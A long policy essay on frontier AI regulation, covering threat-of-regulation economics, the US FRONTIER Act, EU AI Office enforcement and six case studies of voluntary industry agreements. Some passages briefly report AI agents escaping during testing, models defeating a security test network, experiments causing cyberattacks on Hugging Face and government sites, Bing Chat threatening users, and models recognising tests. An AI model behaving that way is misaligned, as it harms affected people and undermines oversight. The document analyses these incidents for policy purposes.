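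AI can change a great deal in that time. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to defeat the UK AI Security Institute's small, weakly defended test network. About eight months later, on 1 December, the Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that these two OpenAI models had defeated its hardest test network in every completed run. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never defeated it. A regulator that noticed a problem in April 2026 and needed the full 42 months could not enforce its first rule until October 2029.

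During the test, nobody was actively defending the network, the models' safeguards were off, and a setup error gave the models some extra access, so the result doesn't show that they could do the same to a well-defended company. A model's success in a test also isn't a harm that a faster law would have prevented. But the comparison suggests that the models that prompted a 42-month process would be several generations old by the time it ended.

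Most of the delay is avoidable. The next table compares three designs, using the earlier example in which rules cost 20 a year for five years and p is 0.5.

| | Yearly review, no law ready | Yearly review, law already passed | Incident starts a review, detailed rules ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting for the review | 12 months | 12 months | 1 month |
| Passing a law | 18 months | None | None |
| Starting enforcement | 12 months | 12 months | 3 months |
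| Total | 42 months | 24 months | 4 months |
| Most effort the threat supports | 15 | 30 | 47 |

The last row gives a reason to prepare rules even if nobody ever uses them. Cutting the delay from 42 months to 4 roughly triples what the company will do voluntarily, without making the rules any harsher. It would probably raise p as well, because a company is more likely to believe in a law that a legislature has already passed. The drawback is that legislators would have to write the law before they knew much about the problem, though they could leave many of the details to a regulator.

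### The threat in the United States

Federal rules looked unlikely in late 2026, so p was low. Trump opposed new legislation and could veto it until January 2029, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens of AI bills across the two chambers. But Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in mid-September that none of those eleven had reached the House floor.

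The most relevant proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which six members of the House, three from each party, introduced on 23 July, the month of the Hugging Face break-in. Its lead sponsors are Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts. Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* sets out duties that grow with the size of the developer:

- Any developer that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would publish a report with each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents.
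- A developer with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over three years would also publish a safety framework, follow it and pay for an independent audit every year.
- Above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, a developer would also have to give a licensed outside verifier continuing access to its records.

A new official in the Commerce Department would have 180 days to write the minimum requirements for frameworks. Penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day, so a large developer that went 100 days without a framework might owe $100 million. That penalty is a far more serious threat than the one in SB 53, which has a maximum of $1 million per violation.

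The bill also gives the commerce secretary discretion to restrict or suspend a model after finding an imminent risk of a catastrophe, which it defines as at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from one incident. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, and the developer could challenge either in court. An outside verifier that saw such a danger would have to tell the secretary within 72 hours. The secretary would then have to consider an order but could decide against one, so a reluctant administration could block escalation without breaking the law.

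Unlike the sudden interventions of June 2026, these orders would come with written reasons, an expiry date and a way to appeal. The fines for ordinary breaches would also add some of the missing middle layers to the enforcement pyramid. But the coverage rule already looks out of date, because most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 fall below its threshold. As training becomes more efficient, the threshold needs to be lowered. The new official could raise it by regulation, but the summary mentions no power to lower it.

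The bill would also stop states from imposing their own duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. The summary lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets, although state attorneys general could opt in to enforcing the federal penalties. An earlier draft would have displaced state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), and a safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The value of replacing state laws with a federal one depends mostly on enforcement, because even a strong federal law could leave developers facing a weaker threat than they face now if the Commerce Department ignored it.

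LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a page on a legislation-tracking site, showed the bill still in committee in early September. Later that month, Rep. Lori Trahan helped lead a bipartisan appeal for House leaders to act immediately, announced in her *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026). If the bill has not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to start again.

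Six companies signed the Joint Commitment two months after the bill appeared. The timing is consistent with an attempt to forestall a law but is weak evidence of one, and some of the companies have asked for binding rules. Lyon (2000) suggests in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* that governments may turn to voluntary agreements, which can be weak tools, when political opposition rules out stronger ones. This explanation fits at least as well, and it would mean that the Commitment resulted from a low p and did little to cause it.

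In *Catalytic Regulation*, Arbel (2026) accepts that mandates have little political support in Washington and proposes rewards instead, including tax credits for safety research, preference in government contracts and a presidential medal. In the threat model, a reward worth R raises the most a company will do from p × C to p × C + R. With p at 0.1, C at 100 and a reward of 20, the limit rises from 10 to 30. Rewards are useful while p is low, but taxpayers must fund many of them, and a company that doesn't want a reward can ignore it.

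For now, most of the regulatory threat in the United States comes from the states. Their fines are small, but they can also sue, as California has sued OpenAI. A developer that expects several more states to act may prefer one national statute, even a fairly demanding one, if it overrides the state laws. Pressure from the states may therefore do more to persuade Congress to act than any finding that voluntary commitments have failed.

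### Europe's first test

In the European Union, the law already exists, so a developer has to judge how likely the Commission is to enforce it. For a company with $20 billion in worldwide turnover, a fine of 3% would be $600 million. Even if its managers saw only a one in ten chance of that, the expected fine would be $60 million.

The first test came from the summer's break-ins. OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the Commission's AI Office documents about them, which the Office judged insufficient. It then formally asked both companies for information on security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models (Bot Mutiny, *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026, relaying an October report by the broadcaster Euronews). By 6 December the Commission was still assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as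 probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that formal investigations could open that month.

This escalation roughly follows the order that dialogue-based governance recommends: a voluntary account, a judgement that it falls short, a formal demand and then perhaps an investigation. The formal requests came about three months after the Hugging Face break-in in July, and an investigation may come five months after it. Those five months exclude the time needed to pass a law and create the power to fine, because Europe had already done both.

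The AI Act might not cover what happened. In *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, Constantin (2026) reports that lawyers disagree about the Act's reach, and some argue that its research exemption protects the kind of testing in which the agents escaped. If they are right, developers will learn that the chance of enforcement over incidents during testing is close to zero until legislators amend the Act. If the Commission wins, developers will probably answer its next voluntary request more fully.

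## What happened when other industries were asked first

No government has yet taken AI developers through the whole five-step cycle, but governments have tried something similar with carmakers, food companies, chemical plants and social networks. Some of those attempts are well documented. As with the Los Angeles restaurant grades, it is hard to tell how much of the improvement would have happened anyway.

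### Carmakers and carbon dioxide

In 1998 the European carmakers' association, ACEA, promised to cut the average carbon dioxide (CO2) emissions of its members' new cars to 140 grams per kilometre by 2008, from about 186 in 1995. On paper, the agreement had almost every part of the five-step cycle. The indicator was simple, ACEA and the European Commission monitored it together, and the Commission published a report every year. The Commission also set a written trigger for legislation. In its *Commission Recommendation on the reduction of CO2 emissions from passenger cars* (1999), it said it intended to propose a law if ACEA missed the target or made too little progress, judged mainly by whether emissions had fallen to 165 to 170 grams by 2003. However, it could excuse a failure outside the industry's control.

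The threat of a law clearly shaped the carmakers' promise. In *Beyond Voluntary*, Milor (2025) reconstructed the negotiations from the industry's archives. The carmakers first offered a cut of 9.5%, which the Commission dismissed as "business as usual". In February 1998 officials showed them proposals for a directive with financial penalties and sales bans, and three weeks later ACEA offered 25%. The companies also worried that the European Parliament, which had suggested a limit of 90 grams, would make any directive stricter.

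Keeping up the pressure afterwards was harder. The table compares ACEA's results with a path of equal yearly cuts from 186 grams to 140. The results come from the European Commission's *Progress report on implementation of the Community's integrated approach* (2010).

| Year | ACEA average, grams per km | Path of equal yearly cuts |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 169 | 168 |
| 2003 | 163 | 158 |
| 2006 | 160 | 147 |
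| 2008 | 152 | 140 |

ACEA passed the 2003 check because the interim target was lenient, although the industry was already about 5 grams behind a steady path to the final target. Over the next three years the average fell by less than 1 gram a year, but reaching the final target required a fall of 4.5 grams a year.

No company had its own target. Milor found that the makers of smaller cars had refused to go below 140 grams to make up for the heavier German and Swedish models, so the members left open who would do what. ACEA also reported only its overall average. Curtis, in *For once, some good news about car makers and CO2*, an editorial for the campaign group Transport & Environment, complained that brands could hide behind that average. This is the same free-rider problem as in Dawson and Segerson's example of two factories.

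The Commission announced binding limits in 2007, a year before the deadline, and the law followed in 2009. *CO2 from passenger cars* (2022), a guide from the environmental policy institute IEEP, describes the law as a response to the failure of voluntary agreements. The law set an average limit of 130 grams, with a separate target for each manufacturer, but it did not apply in full until 2015, seventeen years after the original promise.

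A manufacturer averaging 146 grams would have owed a fine of €1,280 on every car it sold, according to *Abatement Strategies and the Cost of Environmental Regulation* (Reynaert, 2020). Official emissions fell by 14% between 2007 and 2011, and technical progress appeared to be twice as fast as before. Reynaert compared the official ratings with estimates based on the fuel that drivers bought. About 70% of the extra progress appeared only in laboratory tests, where manufacturers could prepare a car with tape, special tyres and software that detected the test. In Reynaert's model, the law cut real emissions by 5%, against an intended 18%.

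The effects of the promise and the law are hard to isolate. The voluntary agreements covered about 90% of sales, which left no comparison group, and several countries changed their car taxes after 2007, just before a recession. But the sequence of events is clear enough. A written threat led the industry to make a better promise, and nine years then passed before the Commission acted on the threat.

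### Sugar in food and drink

Britain tried a voluntary request and a tax on similar products at the same time. In 2016 England's public health agency asked food companies to cut sugar by 20% by 2020 in the foods that give children most of their sugar, such as biscuits, cereals and chocolate. It published the average sugar per 100 grams for each type of food. The government said it might turn to other measures if progress was too slow, but did not specify the measures or what would count as too slow.

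The UK government chose a levy for soft drinks, which it announced in 2016 and introduced in 2018. The Institute for Fiscal Studies' *Assessing recent changes to the Soft Drinks Industry Levy* (2026) gives the current rates as 19.4p per litre for drinks with 5 to 8 grams of sugar per 100 millilitres and 25.9p above that. Drinks with less than 5 grams are exempt, so a company can avoid the levy entirely by changing its recipe.

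The final results come from the UK government's *Sugar reduction* (2022):

| Products | What companies faced | Target | Change in average sugar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food sold in shops | A request | −20% by 2020 | −3.5% since 2015 |
| Food eaten out | A request | −20% by 2020 | −0.2% since 2017 |
| Pre-packed milk drinks | A request and a specific threat | −20% by 2021 | −29.7% since 2017 |
| Soft drinks under the levy | A tax | None | −46% since 2015 |

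People bought 21% more of the drinks covered by the levy, but because the drinks contained so much less sugar, the total sugar in them still fell by about 35%. The total sugar in the foods rose by 7.1%, partly because the pandemic kept people at home.

The milk drinks are the most interesting row for dialogue-based governance. They were exempt from the levy, but Sustain's *Calls for government action as sugar reduction target missed* reports that the government had warned manufacturers it would end the exemption if they missed their target. The milk drinks' result was much closer to the taxed drinks' than to the biscuits'. The levy covers only pre-packed drinks, so cafés faced no such threat, and the sugar in their milkshakes rose by 12.7%. However, the sugar in their other milk drinks fell by 10.2%, so the comparison is not clear-cut.

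Some of the gap between food and drink must come from the recipes. A manufacturer can replace sugar in a drink with sweetener, whereas sugar makes up much of the bulk of a chocolate bar. Foods varied in the same way, with sugar cuts of 14.9% in breakfast cereals and 0.9% in chocolate. So the tax probably doesn't explain the whole difference between 3.5% and 46%, but recipes alone can hardly explain why sugar fell so much in milk drinks.

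The government never introduced an equivalent levy on biscuits or chocolate. It will tighten the drinks levy in January 2028, lowering the threshold to 4.5 grams and ending the exemption for sweetened milk drinks, according to HMRC and HM Treasury. The exemption will end even though makers of pre-packed milk drinks had beaten their target. If a government wants the threat of regulation to encourage cooperation, companies need to believe that cooperating will spare them. There may be good health reasons for the change, but the next industry to receive such an offer may doubt that meeting its target will protect it.

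### Toxic chemicals and the public register

In 1984 a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Congress responded two years later with a law that made American factories report their releases of toxic chemicals every year, as the EPA Alumni Association's *Toxic Substances* recounts. The reports were published in a register called the Toxics Release Inventory, which set no limits on pollution.

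In 1991 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) started a voluntary programme based on the register. The programme, called 33/50, asked companies to cut releases of 17 chemicals from 1988 levels by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995. Maxwell and colleagues used the same 17 chemicals to test their theory about forestalling regulation. Companies chose their own goals and faced no penalty for missing them, but they knew that binding air pollution standards were coming. *Toxic Substances* (1994), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, describes a separate EPA scheme that offered factories six more years to meet those standards if they cut emissions early.

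EPA's *33/50 Program The Final Record* (1999) reports that releases had halved by 1994, a year early. Only 1,294 of 10,167 eligible companies joined, but they included most of the biggest polluters. Between 1988 and 1995 their releases fell by 64%, against 40% for companies that stayed out. This looks like a clear success until the same figures are split at 1990, the last year before the programme began:

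| Change in releases | Before the programme, 1988–1990 | During it, 1990–1995 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that joined | −20% | −55% |
| Companies that did not | −7% | −36% |

Before they were invited, the companies that joined were already making cuts almost three times as fast as those that did not. More than a quarter of the total reduction by 1995 came before the programme began. If participants had cut only as fast as the other companies from 1990 onwards, the overall reduction in those years would have been about a quarter smaller. That is a generous estimate of what joining achieved, because participants were already cutting faster, but it excludes any effect the programme had on companies that did not join.

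EPA also found that reported amounts of the 17 chemicals fell by 47% during the programme, compared with 25% for the others on the register. Some of that gap reflects the Montreal Protocol, an international treaty that was forcing companies to phase out two of the 17 because they damage the ozone layer. But reported amounts of the other 15 fell by half between 1988 and 1995.

Economists have tried to isolate the programme's effect by correcting for the kinds of company that joined. Khanna and Damon (1999) studied the chemical industry and credited the programme with a reduction. Vidovic and Khanna (2007) looked at a longer period and concluded that the decline came from a trend independent of the programme. The head start shown in the table makes the second conclusion easier to believe.

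The programme also took no action against companies that broke their pledges. Of the 779 that set a goal EPA could measure against 1988, 186 missed it, and as a group those 186 released slightly more in 1995 than in 1990. This was publicly visible because companies could decide how much to pollute but had to report it. Several people now recommend the same compromise for AI incidents. Nobody could have noticed that the participants were already ahead without three years of compulsory records from before the programme.

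### Hate speech online

In May 2016 Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube agreed on a code of conduct with the European Commission. They promised to review most reports of illegal hate speech within 24 hours and take down any content that broke the law. Several other platforms joined later.

Outside organisations, not the companies themselves, assessed the platforms by reporting content to them and recording what happened. In the 2021 round, 35 organisations sent 4,543 reports from 22 countries over six weeks, according to eucrim's *6th Evaluation of Code of Conduct on Countering Illegal Hate Speech Online*. The Commission then published each company's results.

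| Round | Reviewed within 24 hours | Removed |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 40% | 28% |
| 2020 | 90% | 71% |
| 2022 | 64% | 64% |
| 2026, under a revised code | 58% | 61% |

The figures for 2016 and 2020 come from Agence Europe, those for 2022 from the European Commission's *EU Code of Conduct against online hate speech* (2022), and the latest from Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published Tiktok's assessment under code of conduct*.

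The early improvement was large and quick, but the code does not explain all of it. In 2017 Germany passed a law with fines of up to €50 million for platforms that mishandled complaints, and a company that hired moderators for Germany would have found it easier to improve in other countries.

The decline after 2020 is harder to explain. By 2022 the EU had agreed the Digital Services Act, a binding law on how platforms handle illegal content, with fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. The companies may have had less to gain from the code once they could no longer use it to prevent a law, which would fit the threat model. Nobody has shown that this caused the decline, and the companies may have had other priorities.

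The Commission brought a revised version of the code into the framework of the new law in January 2025. Platforms can still choose whether to sign the code, but they must meet the Act's duties either way. The EU's code for AI developers works in much the same way. The first results under the revised code were no better than those of 2022. This does not prove that the law failed, because the method and the group of platforms had changed, but the results did not return to their 2020 level.

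The European Commission's *Code of Conduct on countering illegal hate speech online* (2021) warns that the figures do not show how common hate speech is. A platform could remove every reported post while the total amount of hate speech doubled. A higher removal rate is also not always better, since some reported posts are legal. Digital Watch's *EU monitoring highlights platform performance under revised hate speech code* notes that a significant share of the cases in the latest round were in dispute.

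Removal rates also depended on how content was reported. In the latest round, TikTok removed 84% of the content that organisations reported through designated channels and 68% of what came through ordinary ones. An AI developer might similarly respond faster to a known evaluator than to an unknown user, so a regulator should send some of its tests anonymously.

### Women on company boards

People who favour voluntary targets often cite British company boards. Women held 6.9% of board seats at the hundred largest listed companies, the FTSE 100, in 1999 and still only 10% in 2007, according to Henley Business School's *Women on boards*. In 2011 a review led by Lord Davies asked these companies to reach 25% by 2015, and they did. Later reviews extended the request to the FTSE 350 and raised the target to 40% by the end of 2025, an average the companies reached about three years early.

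Diversity UK's *FTSE Women Leaders Review* reports that women hold 43% of FTSE 350 board seats by the latest count, up from 9.5% in 2011. The indicator is simple, because anyone can count the directors listed in an annual report. The reviews published the results every year.

Companies faced some threat of binding rules. The Davies review said the government should keep the right to take stronger measures if the voluntary approach failed. France and several other countries were adopting quotas, and in 2012 the European Commission proposed an EU-wide rule. A British chairman who disliked the idea of a quota could make one less likely by appointing more women to the board.

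The comparison with France is the best evidence that Britain didn't need a binding quota. IAS Plus' *FTSE Women Leaders review publishes 2024 update report* (2024) put women's share of board seats at 42.1% in Britain and 44.7% in France. Britain also progressed much faster after the first target was set than in the years when researchers only counted the women on boards. Neither comparison is conclusive, because attitudes were changing in many countries at once, but together they make it likely that the targets mattered.

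Voluntary targets mattered most where change was easiest. Linklaters' *FTSE Women Leaders Review 2025* quotes the review's finding that women hold 49.5% of non-executive seats in the FTSE 350 but only 15.4% of executive ones. Only 8% of chief executives are women. Non-executive directors work part-time and oversee the managers. A company can recruit one from outside within months, while preparing someone to be finance director may take a decade. A board could therefore meet the target without promoting any woman to run part of the business.

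The average also makes the slower companies look better than they are. The FTSE Women Leaders Review (2026) found that 69% of FTSE 350 companies had met the 40% target themselves, up from 40% of companies in 2021. That is good progress, but nearly a third still fell short. Britain never adopted a quota, but in 2022 its financial regulator introduced a comply-or-explain rule for listed companies that miss the target.

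### Automated vehicles

Of the six cases, self-driving car companies are the most similar to AI developers, and their cars use a lot of AI. The companies understand the software much better than the regulator does, and the public shares the road with the cars they choose to test.

In September 2017 the American road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), published guidance that it described as "a nonregulatory approach". NHTSA's *Automated Driving Systems* (2017) asks companies to document how they are addressing safety and to publish a summary, called a voluntary safety self-assessment. There was no common indicator, baseline, deadline or review. Consumer Reports' *CU comments to NHTSA on the 2017 guidance for automated driving systems* argued at the time that the assessments should be compulsory and detailed.

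That November NHTSA counted 45 manufacturers licensed to test in California and expected the number to reach 60. Four months later an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber published its self-assessment in November 2018, eight months after the crash. The National Transportation Safety Board reported on the crash a year later. Most companies testing automated vehicles had still not published a self-assessment by then, and the Board recommended making the assessments compulsory.

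In June 2021, NHTSA ordered manufacturers and operators of vehicles with automated driving or driver-assistance systems to report crashes, the serious ones within a day. It used its existing investigative powers, so it did not have to wait for Congress. The first ten months of reports covered about 130 crashes involving automated driving systems and nearly 400 involving driver-assistance systems, which leave a human in charge. The order did not require companies to report how many miles the vehicles had driven, so nobody could use the reports to calculate crash rates or compare companies fairly.

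Compulsory reports could also be misleading. In October 2023, another car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi hit her and then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise left the dragging out of its first reports to NHTSA, and in 2024 it agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty. NHTSA could at least enforce its reporting order, whereas a company that left the same fact out of a voluntary self-assessment would have broken no reporting rule.

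No one can tell whether the self-assessments made any vehicle safer, because NHTSA asked for descriptions rather than measurements. They may have helped some engineers organise their thinking. But the request produced no results that a later review could have judged inadequate, and NHTSA did not have even a basic count of crashes until nearly four years later.

### Comparing the six

| Case | Indicator | Threat | Result | What followed | Evidence that asking worked |
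|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmakers | Average CO2 per km | Written, but slow and aimed at the whole industry | 152 grams, against a target of 140 | Law in 2009, in full force from 2015 | Weak: no comparison group |
| Sugar in food | Average sugar per 100 grams | Vague | Down 3.5%, against a target of 20% | No levy on food; a wider one on drinks from 2028 | Fair evidence that it mostly failed |
| Toxic chemicals | Pounds released | Air pollution standards on the way | Down 55% by 1995, against a target of 50% | Programme ended; the register continued | Disputed: participants were already ahead |
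| Hate speech | Share of reports reviewed in 24 hours | German law, then an EU one | From 40% to 90%, then down to 64% | Code joined to the Digital Services Act | Weak: other laws arrived at the same time |
| Women on boards | Share of board seats | Possible quotas | From 9.5% to 43%, against a target of 40% | Comply-or-explain rule in 2022 | Fair: faster than before, and close to France |
| Automated vehicles | None | None stated, though NHTSA had powers | Most companies had published nothing by late 2019 | Compulsory crash reports from 2021 | None: nobody measured safety |

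A simple indicator helps people see what happened, but it does not make companies act. Grams of CO2 and grams of sugar are very simple indicators, yet both programmes that used them missed their targets. The automated vehicle case suggests that having no indicator is worse, because then nobody can establish that a programme has failed.

Having few companies seems to help less than one might expect. ACEA had about nine members and still missed its target, while 350 British companies exceeded theirs on average. Companies in a small group should be able to watch each other more easily, but not if they report only a combined figure.

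Low cost fits the results better as an explanation. Companies moved quickly when they could appoint a part-time director or reformulate a milkshake, and slowly when they had to redesign an engine or a chocolate bar. This is discouraging for AI, because the cheap steps, such as publishing a framework, probably don't reduce risk the most. Delaying a model for three months to fix a safeguard may cost a developer far more than using less sugar would cost a biscuit company.

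Success also tends to accompany a threat that is believable and specific. The milk drink companies knew which tax they would pay and what they had to do to avoid it. The carmakers faced a written threat, but it applied to them collectively, allowed for excuses and depended on a law that would take years to pass. Each carmaker could reasonably expect to sell many cars before paying a fine.

Six cases are weak evidence for these patterns. Four yes-or-no features can combine in sixteen ways, so most combinations are untested. The features also overlap, since the cheap requests tended to have simple indicators. The six programmes are also well known and left public records. Many lesser-known ones have presumably failed without a final report, which would make voluntary requests look more successful here than they are. The sample could also be biased the other way, if companies quietly fixed problems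 after a phone call and no programme was needed.

AI differs from all six in ways that mostly make the task harder. One is that AI changes faster. The carmakers had ten years to reach their target, and grams of CO2 measured the same thing throughout, but the AI benchmark MMLU had almost no room left for improvement after five years.

Measurement is also harder for AI. CO2 has a physical unit and an agreed laboratory test, yet carmakers improved their test results much more than their cars' emissions on the road. Their engineers had to write software that recognised the test, whereas AI models increasingly recognise tests without being programmed to. Reynaert could expose the carmakers' trick because drivers' fuel purchases reflected how much fuel the cars actually used. An AI regulator would need similar evidence, such as records of what agents do in ordinary use.

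Harm can also accumulate while a government waits. Too much sugar damages health gradually, and a government that waited too long can still introduce a tax. CO2 stays in the atmosphere for centuries, so the carmakers' missed target did lasting damage, but each year of delay added only a little to it. Some AI harms, such as fraud or false police tips, build up gradually too, and a regulator can learn from early cases before there are too many. But if a model helped someone release a dangerous pathogen, the first case might be the disaster. None of these six programmes faced a risk of that kind, so their results don't show how well asking first would work against one.

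## The case for waiting before setting binding rules, and the case against

In all six of those programmes, a government that had waited too long could still pass a law afterwards. People who want to hold off on binding rules for AI generally expect the same to be true of AI, and their opponents doubt it. The argument for waiting has six premises:

1. Regulators do not yet know enough to write good rules.
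2. Voluntary reports will teach them.
3. The published measures track the real risk.
4. Companies believe the threat of binding rules.
5. The harm that occurs during the wait is tolerable.
6. Early rules are hard to correct.

Not knowing which rules would work is a reason to wait mainly if mistakes are hard to undo, because otherwise a government could pass a rough rule and improve it later. Dialogue differs from doing nothing because it includes voluntary safety reports, published measures and the threat of binding rules. If the harm done while waiting is bad enough, the other five premises of the case for waiting hardly matter.

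Versions of the argument are common among free-market think tanks and in the Trump administration. In May 2026, Juan Londoño, a policy analyst at the Cato Institute, wrote that officials should avoid "rigid rules that could smother a fast-moving technology" before they understand its benefits. The Cato Institute quotes a similar official view, that AI is too important to "smother in bureaucracy at this early stage". Thierer goes further in *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation* and proposes a formal pause on new rules. This differs from dialogue-based governance because, if legislators promise not to regulate for several years, the probability p in the threat model is zero for that long and companies lose a reason to cooperate.

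### Ignorance as a reason to wait, and as a reason to act

Few people deny that regulators know too little about frontier models, and laws written without enough knowledge have a poor record. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) cite the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, in which Congress tried to anticipate problems with home taping. The personal computer made most of the Act obsolete almost immediately.

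But a lack of evidence is a much stronger reason to delay some laws than others. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper et al., 2025) distinguishes substantive rules, which limit what a company can do, from process rules, which make it document and disclose information. Banning a food ingredient is a substantive rule, while requiring a nutrition label is a process rule. Not knowing whether an ingredient is harmful may justify delaying a ban, but it makes the label more urgent.

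One proposal lists fifteen process goals for AI, including registration of frontier models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. A regulator can pursue these without knowing which risk will be the worst.

Another problem with waiting for evidence is that the evidence that turns up unprompted is a biased sample. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft patched the problem but never published a report on the cause. Harms that are easy to measure get more study than subtle ones, and companies that would face the rules employ or fund many of the researchers. Disasters that have not happened yet leave no record. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before the tenth killed its crew, and Casper and colleagues think those successes made it easier to neglect warnings.

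They also compare today's calls for more evidence with old arguments about tobacco. In 1965, a year after the US surgeon general had linked smoking to lung cancer, a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action without "reasonably positive evidence". The comparison is a little unfair to people who ask for evidence in good faith. Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors, whose article they criticise, demand a high standard of evidence only for "highly committal policy". A duty to report incidents commits a government to very little, so the two groups could probably agree on one.

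California's governor, Gavin Newsom, moved in roughly this direction. In 2024 he vetoed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risks from the largest models, and asked for an approach "rooted in science and fact". A year later he signed SB 53, which mostly requires plans and reports.

The best reply to Casper and colleagues is that process rules can be burdensome too. Wildeford describes how environmental reviews required by the US National Environmental Policy Act sometimes take more than four or five years, with lawsuits adding further delay. These reviews have held up clean energy projects that would have helped the environment. The law is almost entirely a process rule, since it requires agencies to study harm but not to avoid it. Much of the burden arises because builders must wait until the agency has finished its study. A compulsory assessment before an AI system's release could also cause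 delays, but a report that a developer files after an incident does not.

Some people would deal with ignorance by legislating only in general terms. The Washington Examiner's *Trump AI framework puts ball in Congress's court* argues that Congress cannot write technical requirements fast enough, so it should set durable principles and tell NIST to develop the tests. This is sensible, but it doesn't support waiting, because the principles would be law.

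Winter and Bullock take another middle position. They accept that regulators don't know enough, and want governments to avoid heavy rules for now while spending almost without limit on expertise, information and flexible legal powers. Recruiting specialists and setting up secure testing takes years, so a government that begins once the danger is obvious will probably begin too late.

### What voluntary reports leave out

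Developers disclosed a good deal in 2026 that no law clearly required, which is the best evidence that regulators can learn from voluntary reports. But developers left things out even where they had a duty to report. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, OpenAI did not report a May incident involving RubyGems, a site where programmers share code. OpenAI has also not said whether it told the EU's AI Office about a June breach of an Australian government health portal.

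Uncertainty about what the EU's reporting duty covers may explain part of this. If a company stays quiet when its duty is unclear, a regulator that relies on voluntary reports should expect to miss more. LawAI recommends reading the duty more broadly and giving companies stronger incentives to voluntarily report what falls outside it.

Reports also depend on somebody having written the danger down. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that warns companies against doing so, because an engineer's worried email can be shown to a jury. A company that follows this advice may have little to report, even if it answers a regulator honestly. This is another reason to pair a duty to report with a duty to keep records.

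### Trusting the measures and the threat

Current indicators provide little information about rare and severe harm, so a dashboard could improve while the worst risk grew. Defenders of waiting can rightly answer that binding rules need measures too, and that a bad indicator is easier to replace on a dashboard than in a statute. But while a bad measure in a rule makes companies spend money on the wrong thing, one in a periodic review can make the wait look successful and so prolong it. A regulator could guard against this by announcing in advance that it will count an indicator nobody can trust as a failed one.

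A strict US federal law is a weak threat while Trump can veto it. Londoño (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, observes that members of the Congress elected in November want heavier regulation, and sees the veto as an opening for a light-touch law instead. If developers agree, they will expect a mild law at most, and that prospect can motivate only modest voluntary effort.

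One reply is that the US government can already hurt a developer without a new law, as it did when it forced two Anthropic models offline in June. But the threat of this improves companies' conduct only if they know what they must do to avoid it. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) therefore calls for an intermediate option.

A better reply is that voluntary standards have become binding before. Liu (2026), in *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers*, compares two American cases. NIST published a voluntary cybersecurity framework in 2014. Auditors began organising their yearly checks of federal agencies around it, and in 2017 an executive order required agencies to use it. Agencies that did badly risked losing part of their computing budgets. Contractors and other companies then adopted the framework, and states including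 Ohio and Utah gave firms that followed such standards a defence against lawsuits over data breaches.

In the other case, the Obama administration published a Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights in 2012 and said it wanted to make it law. Industry called the 2015 draft excessive, and privacy groups said it was full of loopholes. No member of Congress sponsored the draft, and it never became law.

Liu's explanation is that the government controls its own agencies' budgets and buys from contractors, but had no similar leverage over companies that collect personal data. The government does buy a lot of AI, which is encouraging, but contracts work best on the products an agency buys. Most of the trouble in 2026 came from models companies were still testing, and an agency would have to write its contracts very broadly to cover them. Even the cybersecurity framework remains voluntary for most private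 companies.

### Harm during the wait

MacCarthy and Beier (2026), in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, think the summer of 2026 showed that the harm is not tolerable. Badly designed experiments led to cyberattacks on Hugging Face and on government websites in Australia and the United States. They also cite a report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. All of these incidents happened before the public could use the models, so a law that covered only how people use AI, as some supporters of setting principles first would like, might not have applied.

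The number of incidents is alarming, but the known damage was small. Regulation can also do harm. Winter and Bullock argue that excessive rules on nuclear power kept countries burning dirtier fuels, and that the resulting air pollution probably killed hundreds of thousands of people. AI might bring comparable benefits in medicine or energy, and if rules delayed those benefits, the people who missed out would never know the reason.

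The strength of this point depends on the rule. R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar "Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act" is AI Authoritarianism* (2026) criticizes a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would pause AI development indefinitely and allow prison sentences of up to 20 years. It mentions a projected $10.3 trillion of investment in AI infrastructure by 2032. A pause could plausibly put much of that investment at risk, but a requirement to report a break-in within 15 days could not.

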